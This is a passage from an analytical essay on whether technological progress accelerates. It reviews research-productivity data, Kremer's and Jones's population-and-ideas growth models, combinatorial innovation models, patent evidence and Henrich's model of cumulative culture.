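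Kurzweil answered Modis that the law already includes S-curves, because each paradigm levels off while exponential growth continues from one to the next. Modis had already argued that a series of small S-curves lies inside a larger one, which also levels off. They disagree about whether a successor will always be ready when a paradigm runs out. Kurzweil points out that one has been ready at least four times in computing, as engineers went from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. That is a respectable record, but it comes from a single industry.

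### Curves of cost and performance

Computers provide some evidence of acceleration. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the 20th century and found that the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001. Modis objects that this double exponential comes from dividing performance by price. That doesn't explain much, because a steady exponential rise divided by a steady exponential fall is a faster steady exponential. Nagy and colleagues also found, in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), that doubling times had shortened in all six of the long series they examined, which covered storage, transmission and computation.

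The acceleration does not seem to have lasted. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The performance per dollar of these processors, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, doubled about every two and a half years.

Most technologies seem to improve more steadily than computing. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy and colleagues gathered data on the cost and production of 62 technologies. They used six formulas to forecast costs from various past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, gave the best forecasts. It says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a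 constant percentage each year, was close behind. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5 per cent for each year further ahead.

The two laws perform similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If a product gets 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every five years, its cost falls by about 4.4 per cent a year. On a graph against time, this looks like Moore's law. But if production stopped, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost.

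Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. In the simplest version, someone who has seen m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead should expect an error with variance

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term is the build-up of future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates in long forecasts. With five yearly changes to go on and shocks of about 10 per cent, the typical error is a factor of 1.4 after five years and 2.7 after twenty. When Farmer and Lafond tested a fuller version on past data, the errors were about as large as the model predicted.

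If acceleration were common, these forecasts would regularly have underestimated progress. A constant rate of improvement describes most of the technologies well over a few decades, though the rate differs between them.

### What a steady curve costs

A graph of steady growth in chip performance doesn't show how many people it took to sustain that growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so money spent on equipment counts as extra researchers. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers who produce that growth.

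The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a roughly constant growth rate known as Moore's law. But the research effort behind each doubling grew more than 18-fold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, so research productivity fell by the same factor. If progress is proportional to effort, a doubling in the mid-2010s would have taken about 36 years with the research effort of the early 1970s.

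Chips ought to be the best case for Kurzweil's law, since engineers design each generation on computers that contain the previous one. But keeping up the pace of progress took growing resources. If better tools had been enough, a team of constant size would have kept it up. Kurzweil includes this growth in the law, but research on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually absorb the whole economy.

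The same study found falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States had risen by a factor of 23, while productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because growth also slowed, to a little over half its earlier rate. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, report that aggregate research productivity halves about every thirteen years, and mention a recent boost from large language models.

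"Falling productivity" here refers to percentage growth per researcher. This is the right measure because a feedback loop accelerates only if the gains rise faster than the stock they build on. The term can mislead, though, because productivity has risen sharply when counted in transistors per researcher. Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, engineers add as many as in all previous generations together.

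### Why ideas get harder to find

One explanation is depletion, or fishing out: researchers find the easy ideas first, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Chip features used to be thousands of atoms wide, and Kurzweil expected them to shrink to just a few atoms by 2019, when they could shrink no further. Growth equations include a depletion parameter to represent this effect.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another cause in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists then need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. Jones found that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

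Either cause would lower research productivity, but the two may affect software differently. A copy of a trained AI model does not have to study the subject again, so the burden of knowledge should slow it less. It would still face the same depleted stock of ideas.

A defender of accelerating returns can object that productivity within one field is the wrong measure. Someone who followed only vacuum tubes would have seen research on them die out just as transistors made computers far better. Fields may always decline with age while new ones keep overall progress going, which is essentially Kurzweil's point about successive paradigms.

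The figures for the whole economy partly answer this objection, because they include new industries and still show a fall in research productivity. But that fall could occur even if work on each product were as productive as ever. If researchers spread out over a growing number of products, total effort can rise while the effort per product stays the same. Research productivity has also fallen within single technologies, which is evidence against this explanation. So, judging by economic statistics, new fields have probably not made up for the decline of old ones, though the statistics may miss a good deal, such as the value of free products.

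### How ideas in AI research come and go

Lu and colleagues consider depletion an incomplete explanation. In their view, theories based on it assume that difficulty is a property of the ideas and that the only thing that matters about researchers is how many there are. They suspect that a large field can also make ideas scarce because everyone in it looks in the same place.

They tested this on 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They count every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea becomes established when it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it dies after three years without that status, though it can come back. They follow these ideas through three breakthroughs: AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012; the Transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models run; and large language models themselves.

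AlexNet and the Transformer each brought a burst of new ideas, followed by a decline. Each also raised the apparent ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later fell below it instead of settling there. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. With language models, the number began to bend downwards before it reached its new ceiling. The study found the same cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining protein shapes, the imaging method cryo-EM and the AI system AlphaFold.

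Lu and colleagues blame the concentration of research on fewer topics. They measured how unevenly papers are spread across keywords, on a scale from 0 (all keywords equally common) to 1. The figure had barely changed for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent, and 54 per cent of the nearly 919,000 moves researchers made between parts of computer science were into AI. New ideas in the rest of computer science became rarer than before 2012. This complicates the hope that new fields will restore overall productivity, since a new field may grow partly by drawing researchers away from others.

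The narrowing of attention is better established than the claim that stronger breakthroughs run out sooner. That claim depends on two completed cycles and part of a third, and the study has no independent measure of each breakthrough's strength. The curve for each cycle has six adjustable numbers, but the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, provides only about six yearly points, so the curve could fit almost any pattern in them. The downturn under language models is even more doubtful, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. An idea counts as established only if it also appears in ten papers the following year, so any delay in cataloguing the papers of 2025 would make the latest ideas look scarcer than they are.

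Counting nouns is also a poor measure of what the ideas achieve. According to the study, each of the three breakthroughs was more capable than the last. New terms can become scarce in a field while its machines keep improving, much as people invented most other technology after toolmakers stopped adding steps to blade-making ten thousand years ago.

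## More people, more ideas

If ideas keep getting harder to find, progress can hold its pace only while the number of people looking for them grows. The main economic explanation of acceleration starts from that number and describes a feedback loop between people and ideas. The loop depends on people being able to share ideas without using them up.

### Why everyone can use the same idea

In economics, a good is rival if one person's use of it interferes with someone else's. Bread is rival, but any number of people can use the same recipe at once. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) contrasts a design with a skill such as the ability to add. Someone who can add cannot work in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design costs almost nothing to copy, and people can still use it after the designer dies.

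Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte hard disk and then makes 100,000 of them a year in one factory. A second factory with the same number of workers doubles the output without repeating the design work. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte disk, the two factories would produce three times the original storage. Doubling everything more than doubles the result because the better design improves every disk from both factories.

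The same holds for a whole economy. Charles Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. If two isolated countries, one with 10 million people and one with 100 million, each produce one useful invention a year per million people, everyone in the larger country gets 100 new inventions a year to use, compared with ten in the smaller one.

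Patents, secrecy and distance can still keep an idea from people who could use it. Romer also warns that a large population is not enough for growth. In his model, the growth rate depends on how much human capital the economy has, and an economy with too little may not grow at all.

### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, joined this property of ideas to Thomas Malthus's claim that the available technology limits population. In the model, total output Y comes from technology A, the number of people p and a fixed amount of land T:

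Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate for land's share, 1 − α. At that value, if the population grew eightfold with the same land and technology, income per person would halve.

Malthus claimed that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore raises incomes only until population growth brings them back down. If land's share is one third, population ends up proportional to A³, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the old income. Ashraf and Galor's *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) found this pattern across countries before 1500, when better technology and better land went with denser populations but not with noticeably higher incomes.

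The model also needs a source of new technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that inventions improve technology by a percentage. The growth rate of A is then gp, where g stands for the inventiveness of one person. Since population is proportional to A³, it grows three times as fast as technology:

(dp/dt)/p = 3gp

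(For other land shares, 1/(1 − α) replaces the 3.) The population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with r = 2.

Each doubling of the population therefore takes half as long as the one before, because more people produce more inventions and each invention reaches everyone. This happens even though people in the model do not become cleverer or better organised.

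Kremer compared population with its growth rate over the last million years and found that growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. The early figures are partly guesswork, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. It could also arise if technology sped up by itself and population followed. Kremer replies that technology would then have to grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such speedup.

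The assumption most open to doubt is that each person's chance of inventing something stays constant. When more people share the same land, they are poorer, and poor people may have less time and schooling for invention. Kremer calculates that extra people would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance rose faster than the cube of income. The economist Ester Boserup had proposed a different link, in which crowding forces people to adopt new methods. If so, rising incomes should have weakened the pressure to invent, but over most of history incomes and invention rose together.

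### Regions that lost contact

A better test would compare isolated regions with different populations. Around the end of the ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five regions started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed technology faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Europeans renewed contact with the Americas.

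| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as initial population. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer reasons that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of exactly this order would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

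Those odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but any factor that increases with land area, not only population, would put the regions in the same order. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals, and so probably more that people can domesticate. Old World farmers had wheat, cattle, sheep and horses, while Australia had nothing comparable. A larger area also has more climates and more neighbouring peoples to learn from. Five regions are too few to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of having more inventors.

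Tasmania is the most helpful case, because a lack of farm animals cannot explain why Tasmanians no longer made the bone tools their ancestors had made. A small, isolated population might explain it. One island is limited evidence, though, and Tasmania's population density may have been higher than Australia's. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert.

The model predicts the regions' ranking better than their actual population densities. Its figure for the Americas is about a sixth of the real density. It also matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if the growth rate rises by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the figure from the world data. At that rate, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 per cent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573. World population actually grew by about 0.25 per cent a year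 in the 16th century. Kremer calls the assumptions behind the calculation heroic, and suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality account for some of the mismatch.

### Crops, institutions and coal

Garfinkel doubts the mechanism as well as the long hyperbolic trend. He argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the model probably exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation. Farming societies also grew without inventing anything, by clearing land with familiar tools, spreading crops and animals to new places, and building up stocks of draft animals.

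Institutions are another candidate. In the same discussion, Roodman replies that economists' "technology" already includes them, because A covers everything that affects how much a society gets out of its land and labour. More people may also mean more societies that try out different laws and customs, and other societies can copy the ones that work. Garfinkel is sceptical that institutions accumulate in the way inventions do. Roodman's reading is standard in economics and lets the equation account for institutions, but it defines A so broadly that hardly any historical finding could count against the equation.

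Garfinkel summarises the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution as an example of an explanation based on energy. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and England had cheap coal. Developing machines that burned coal and saved labour was therefore profitable there, though it might have lost money anywhere else. In this account, the number of potential inventors matters less than whether anyone has a reason to invent.

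Garfinkel also applies the theory to an extreme case that he admits is unfair. He imagines today's population on a larger Earth with the technology of 10,000 BCE. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, the theory implies that these billions of foragers would soon innovate faster than the modern world does, which few people would expect. A defender can answer that foragers have no writing, schools or fast communication, but then population size alone no longer explains the pace of innovation. Under the rival explanations, more people can still find more ideas, but this isn't what set the speed of growth.

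### Duplication and depletion

Kremer's simple model assumes that inventors never duplicate one another's work and that ideas never get harder to find. Jones drops both assumptions. In the notation that Ord uses for Jones's equation,

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β.

The duplication parameter, λ, determines how much a larger number of researchers helps. Suppose technology is growing by 1 per cent a year and the number of researchers doubles. If λ is 1, growth doubles to 2 per cent. If λ is 0.5, because many of them pursue the same ideas, growth rises only to 1.4 per cent. (λ can also exceed 1, if researchers in a larger community learn more from each other or can specialise more.)

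The depletion parameter, β, determines how much past progress slows further progress. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles, unless more researchers join. If β is 3, the growth rate falls to an eighth, so maintaining it takes eight times as many researchers, even if none of them duplicate each other's work. Jones estimates β from the fall in American research productivity, assuming λ is 1, and gets about 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips.

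What happens in the long run depends on L:

- If L stays constant, growth fades. With β at 1, technology that starts out growing by 1 per cent a year takes 100 years to double, and by then it grows by only 0.5 per cent.
- If L grows at a constant rate n, the growth of technology settles at λn/β, which is exponential. With λ at 1, β at 3 and 1 per cent more researchers each year, technology grows by a third of a per cent a year.
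- If L shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. Suppose technology is growing by 1 per cent a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 per cent a year. With the same λ and β, it never gets more than 59 per cent above its starting level.

Hyperbolic growth requires L to grow faster as technology improves, which is what population does in Kremer's model. With everyone counted as a potential inventor and incomes at subsistence, the growth exponent for population becomes

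r = 1 + λ − β(1 − α)

| λ | β | Land's share, 1 − α | r | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | hyperbolic (Kremer's simple model) |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.67 | hyperbolic |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | exponential |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.75 | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 3 | 1/10 | 1.7 | hyperbolic |

Garfinkel reports that the hyperbola may disappear when one of the model's key parameters is estimated from more recent data, and that the method of estimation matters. For example, Jones's figure of 3 for the American economy, combined with a land share of one third, makes r exactly 1, and any duplication among inventors pushes r lower. Kremer derived more favourable values, 1.2 for λ and 0.6 for β, but partly by assuming that population growth had been proportional to population, so they are not independent evidence that it was.

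In the last row of the table, however, growth is strongly hyperbolic even with β at 3, because land's share is only a tenth, as it might be once tools and buildings count as a separate input. Early farmers probably depended on land more than that, but an estimate of β from 20th-century America may not apply to them either. The loop between people and ideas could have produced acceleration in the ancient world, but nobody knows these parameters for that period well enough to say that it must have.

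### When richer people had fewer children

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology instantly, which cannot remain true as growth accelerates. If land's share of output is one third, incomes stay at subsistence only while population grows three times as fast as technology. When technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population would have to grow by 3 per cent, but world population has never grown by more than 2.3 per cent a year, so incomes rise.

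For most of history, richer parents raised more children, so higher incomes alone would not have broken the loop. But at recent income levels, fertility has fallen as income has risen, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer lists several possible reasons. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children, especially as women's earnings rise relative to men's. Education and changes in how families pass money between generations may also play a part.

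Whichever reason matters most, better technology still makes people richer but no longer produces more potential inventors. According to the United Nations figures that Jones uses, fertility in high-income countries averaged 1.7 children per woman between 2015 and 2020, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. If such rates spread and last, the third case in the list above applies to the whole world. Jones calls this outcome the empty planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

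The number of researchers kept growing after the transition because a larger share of people went into research. Jones attributes 0.7 percentage points of the roughly 2 per cent annual growth in American income per person since 1950 to this rising share, and only 0.3 points to population growth. Better education and other one-off gains account for the rest. The share cannot rise forever, but it still has a lot of room to grow. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as full-time researchers, and in 2016 women made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors. But on Jones's central estimate, even seven times as many researchers would produce only a one-time gain in incomes, eventually reaching about 90 per cent.

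Spending more on research does not restore the feedback loop either, as long as the researchers are people. A richer economy can afford a larger research budget, but researchers' wages rise along with everyone else's. If the budget and wages both double, the budget pays for the same number of researchers. To restore the loop, growth has to increase the number of innovators, which requires the cost of each one to fall relative to output.

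Births are only one way to turn output into more innovators. Suppose that each doubling of technology multiplies the number of innovators by 2^s. The growth exponent for technology is then 1 + λs − β, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λs exceeds β. In Kremer's farming world s was 3, but since the demographic transition births have contributed zero or a negative amount to s. Any new way of turning output into innovators would raise s again. Ord discusses a case in which the innovators are software and their number rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, so s is 1. If innovators didn't duplicate one another's work, that would be enough for acceleration if ideas became harder to find as slowly as they have for computer chips, but far too little if they became harder to find as quickly as in the American economy as a whole.

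## New techniques from combinations of old ones

The feedback loop between people and ideas weakens once better technology stops increasing the number of inventors. A second mechanism could speed up progress even if that number stayed the same. Most inventions combine things that already exist, and each new invention can then become part of later ones. The glider and the internal combustion engine made the aeroplane possible, and the aeroplane made the aircraft carrier possible.

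### How combinations multiply

A set of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 components give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950. The number of combinations of three or more components grows even faster.

| Components | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |

With ten times as many components, there are about ten times as many candidates for each place in a group. The number of possible pairs therefore grows roughly 100-fold, and the number of possible triples roughly 1,000-fold.

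If inventors turned a fixed share of all pairs into new components every year, the yearly gain would rise with the square of the number of components, so r = 2 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. This is the same hyperbolic growth as in Kremer's model, but without any growth in population. Combining components in groups of three would give r = 3.

### A long plateau and a sudden rise

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from an equation that covers groups of every size:

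M_{t+1} = M_t + α₁C(M_t, 1) + α₂C(M_t, 2) + α₃C(M_t, 3) + …

M_t is the number of distinct items at time t, and C(M_t, i) is the number of possible groups of i of those items. α_i is the chance that a particular group of i items yields something new in one step. The first term represents inventions that modify a single item.

In their numerical example, the chance of producing a new item in a given step is 1 in 100 for a single item, 1 in 10,000 for a pair, 1 in a million for a group of three, and so on. With M existing items, the expected number of new items per step then simplifies to 1.01^M − 1. When there are ten items, changes to single items yield an average of 0.1 new items per step and the 45 pairs add only 0.0045, so something new appears about once in ten steps. The table shows the average course from ten items onward, in a version of the model where new items can appear at any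 moment.

| Items | New items per step | Growth per step | Steps since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.1% | 67 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 1.2% | 129 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 181 |
| 160 | 3.9 | 2.4% | 219 |
| 320 | 23 | 7.2% | 237 |
| 640 | 582 | 91% | 241.6 |
| infinite | – | – | 241.7 |

The first doubling takes 67 steps, and the doubling from 320 to 640 takes four. Early growth looks flat but is exponential, at about 1 per cent per step, and most of it comes from changes to single items. Combinations add little until there are enough items to combine. At 320 items, they account for about 20 of the 23 new items per step. Growth speeds up without any change in the chances or any outside event.

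Things also go out of use, as harnesses and buggies did after the car arrived. When Steel and colleagues gave each item a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in each step, the number of items grew explosively in seven of their ten simulated runs, and the other three runs died out. Runs that reached about 100 items usually began to grow explosively soon afterwards.

### Fitting the Industrial Revolution

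Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, use the same equation, with groups of up to four goods, to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people had been tinkering in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, that a take-off was inevitable, and that it happened in England largely by accident. In their model, rulers who seize inventions lower the chance of success, which can delay the take-off but not prevent it. The take-off is certain only because the model leaves out the possibility that a society loses techniques faster than it gains them, as happened in the three runs that died out.

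Koppl and colleagues' model follows world output from AD 1 to 2015 reasonably well with nine parameters, only four of which describe how goods combine. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because population is an input taken from historical estimates, which already contain a long plateau and a steep rise. Population grew about 43-fold from 170 million at the start of the simulation to its 2015 level, and in their formula this alone multiplies output by about 12.

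The number of goods isn't realistic either. The simulation starts in AD 1 with 50 goods in one version and 88 in another, and both fit the same history. Steel and colleagues suggest that Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier, so M works more like an index of technology than a count of goods.

This makes the model nearly useless for predicting a date. In the numerical example above, raising α₁ from 1 to 1.1 per cent, and the chances for larger groups correspondingly, moves the explosion, on average, from step 242 to step 212. Nobody can measure such chances in a real economy to within a tenth. Koppl and colleagues decline to make a forecast. Their equation also has nothing to slow growth after the take-off, although world population and output have both fallen behind the accelerating curves they once followed.

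### The limit on testing

A fixed chance of success for every group implies that inventors try every group and give each the same attention, however many there are. As the number of items grows from 10 to 320, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 51,040, and the number of groups of three from 120 to 5.4 million.

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes the model, trying to combine two ideas takes research money and some luck. Weitzman's example is Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb. The number of possible pairs soon exceeds the number anyone can afford to try. Weitzman concludes that the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than the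 supply of possible ideas does.

Suppose a laboratory can test 5,000 pairs of components a year, and one test in 100 produces a useful invention. With 100 components, it can test all 4,950 pairs in a year and gains about 50 inventions. With 1,000 components there are 499,500 pairs, but the laboratory can still test only 5,000 of them a year, so it still gains about 50 inventions a year and its growth is now linear.

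If the laboratory's budget grew in proportion to its stock of inventions, the yearly gain would too, and growth would be exponential. The growth rate would rise only if the number of successful tests each year grew faster than the stock. As long as people do the testing, that depends largely on the size of the population and how much time people spend on research. The second mechanism can therefore work without population growth only until untested combinations accumulate.

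### Two centuries of patents

American patents offer a way to count combinations. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. For example, code 505/160 covers measuring or testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) treated the roughly 161,000 codes as components and each distinct set of codes on a patent as a combination, and tracked both from 1790 to 2010.

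Seventy-seven per cent of patents in this period have at least two codes. Patents with a single code made up nearly half of all patents in the 19th century, but only about 12 per cent by the end of the period. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept pace with patents. About 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and this share barely changed in almost 200 years.

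This is good evidence that inventors mostly recombine existing technologies, and that they can do so for a long time with few new components. But it doesn't show a combinatorial explosion in invention, because the number of combinations in use rose only in step with patents, while the number of possible combinations grew faster. If the supply of possible combinations had been what limited invention, inventors should have produced far more patents. Weitzman's limit fits this pattern better, and it would also help to explain why research productivity has fallen even as possible combinations have increased.

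The slowdown in new codes may partly reflect how patents are classified. When examiners introduce a code, the office also applies it to older patents that fit, so a code introduced in 1990 can appear to date from 1860 if one patent from that year qualifies. Youn and colleagues also point out that their data contain no information about the quality of inventions. The share of multi-code patents whose codes all belong to the same broad class fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, began to rise around 1970 and has since reached about half. This rise is one sign that recent combinations are less adventurous.

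### Most combinations are useless

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) repeats an anecdote in which the economist George Akerlof agrees that the number of possible combinations is huge, but asks whether most of them aren't like chicken ice cream. Jones calculates the value of a growing number of recipes if most are bad and people use only the best one.

Suppose the values of recipes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that very good recipes are very rare. Ten ingredients, each of which a cook can include or leave out, give 1,024 recipes, and the best of them is worth about 7.5 on average. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and the best is worth about 14.4 on average. A thousandfold increase in the number of recipes therefore doesn't quite double the value of the best one. For this reason, if researchers work through an exponentially growing number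 of ingredients, productivity in Jones's model grows only exponentially, even though the number of recipes grows much faster.

The result depends on how rare the best recipes are. If extreme successes were more common than in the exponential case, as in a Pareto distribution, the same explosion of recipes would make productivity explode too. If they were rarer, productivity might grow only linearly.

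Jones prefers the exponential case, partly because of the number of new ideas. In that case, the best recipes are very rare, so a typical improvement is small and steady growth takes more and more improvements. According to a later version of *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the number of academic publications has grown by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year since 1970. Patents have multiplied too, though changes in patent law make them harder to compare over time. The evidence favours small improvements, but it consists of counts of documents, and people may publish for many reasons.

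The same version addresses the objection that nobody could evaluate so many recipes. It proposes that researchers may reject the bad ones at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. This works when researchers can recognize a bad combination without testing it. Edison could not tell by looking which materials would make a lasting filament, so he had to test them.

Old ingredients may also drop out of use. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) presents a model in which growth starts out hyperbolic. If each invention becomes useless after a certain number of newer ones have appeared, the stock of usable inventions stops growing and the total number of inventions grows only linearly. If usefulness fades more slowly and never quite disappears, an explosion remains possible, as long as inventors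 combine enough items at a time. The patent codes suggest that whole technologies rarely fall out of use. Youn and colleagues found that 89 per cent of all codes appeared on patents applied for since 2000. Individual patents do age, however, since later patents cite them less.

### When knowledge gets harder to check

Testing may also become more expensive as knowledge grows. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, includes this cost in a growth model. With A for the stock of knowledge, a simplified form of the equation is

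dA/dt = aA^φ − κA^θ

The first term is the production of new knowledge, where a includes both research effort and AI's contribution. The second is the burden of producing and validating knowledge, including peer review, prototypes and regulation. The constant κ sets the size of this burden, and θ sets how fast it rises with the stock of knowledge.

If θ is larger than φ, the effort needed for validation eventually catches up with the production of ideas, and knowledge stops growing at (a/κ)^(1/(θ−φ)). With φ at 0.5, θ at 1, a at 1 and κ at 0.1, the ceiling is 100. Halving κ raises it to 400. Easier validation or more capable AI can therefore allow much more growth, but the growth still fades to zero. The ceiling would disappear only if validation effort rose more slowly with knowledge than the production of ideas does.

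Tritsaris assumes this form of the cost and does not estimate it from data. The ceiling appears because the equation subtracts the cost from knowledge itself, so a society could lose established knowledge merely because the cost of checking had grown too high. If the cost only slowed the arrival of new knowledge, knowledge would have no ceiling, although its growth could still become very slow.

### What cheap tests would change

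Cheap automatic tests would loosen Weitzman's limit even where they could not replace full trials. Suppose that one combination in 10,000 works, and that a quick screen rejects 99 per cent of the useless ones without losing any good ones. The success rate in full trials then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) considers AI as an aid to this kind of search.

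Such a screen makes each trial about a hundred times more productive, but this is a one-time gain. For growth to accelerate, testing has to keep improving as technology does. If each doubling of the stock of inventions doubled the testing budget and halved the cost of a test, the number of tests would quadruple. At a constant success rate, that would again give r = 2, with no additional people.

Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. A proof checker accepts or rejects a complete formal proof without human judgement. But it can't distinguish an important theorem from a pointless one, and people chose the goal for the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Software is also quick to test, but a test covers only the behaviour its writer thought of, and passing every test doesn't show that anyone needs the program.

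Plant breeders have to wait much longer. A computer may help them choose which varieties to cross, but wheat still takes a season to grow, and breeders need several seasons to find out how a new variety copes with drought and disease. More fields would let them test more varieties at once, but each trial would take just as long.

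## How groups keep and improve what they know

A third mechanism behind accelerating growth is cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over generations. Inventors can only combine techniques that somebody still knows, but the models of population and of combination mostly leave out the possibility that techniques are lost. Every skill has to pass from people who have it to people who don't, and learners make mistakes. The build-up therefore depends on the balance between copying errors, which degrade a skill, and the few learners who surpass their teachers through luck or experiment, whom others can then copy. A larger group should have more of these exceptional learners.

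### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this balance into an equation. It models one skill, such as making nets, among N learners. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. The most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount α, and β_H measures how widely the results spread. (Henrich writes plain β, but the H is added here to distinguish it from the unrelated depletion parameter β.) A skill with a large α is hard to copy. A large β_H helps because when learners make very different mistakes, some turn out to be improvements.

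Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average of this curve lies 0.577β_H above its peak, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β_H below the teacher. The teacher, as the best of N people, is expected to be β_H ln N above the old average. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the teacher's lead minus the copying loss:

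Δz̄ = β_H ln N − (α − 0.577β_H) = −α + β_H(0.577 + ln N)

The group improves if N is larger than e^(α/β_H − 0.577). When α/β_H is 7, this threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. Only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher at this ratio, so a group of 616 has such a learner roughly every other generation, which is just enough to make up for the imperfect copies.

| α/β_H | Smallest group that can sustain the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
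|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
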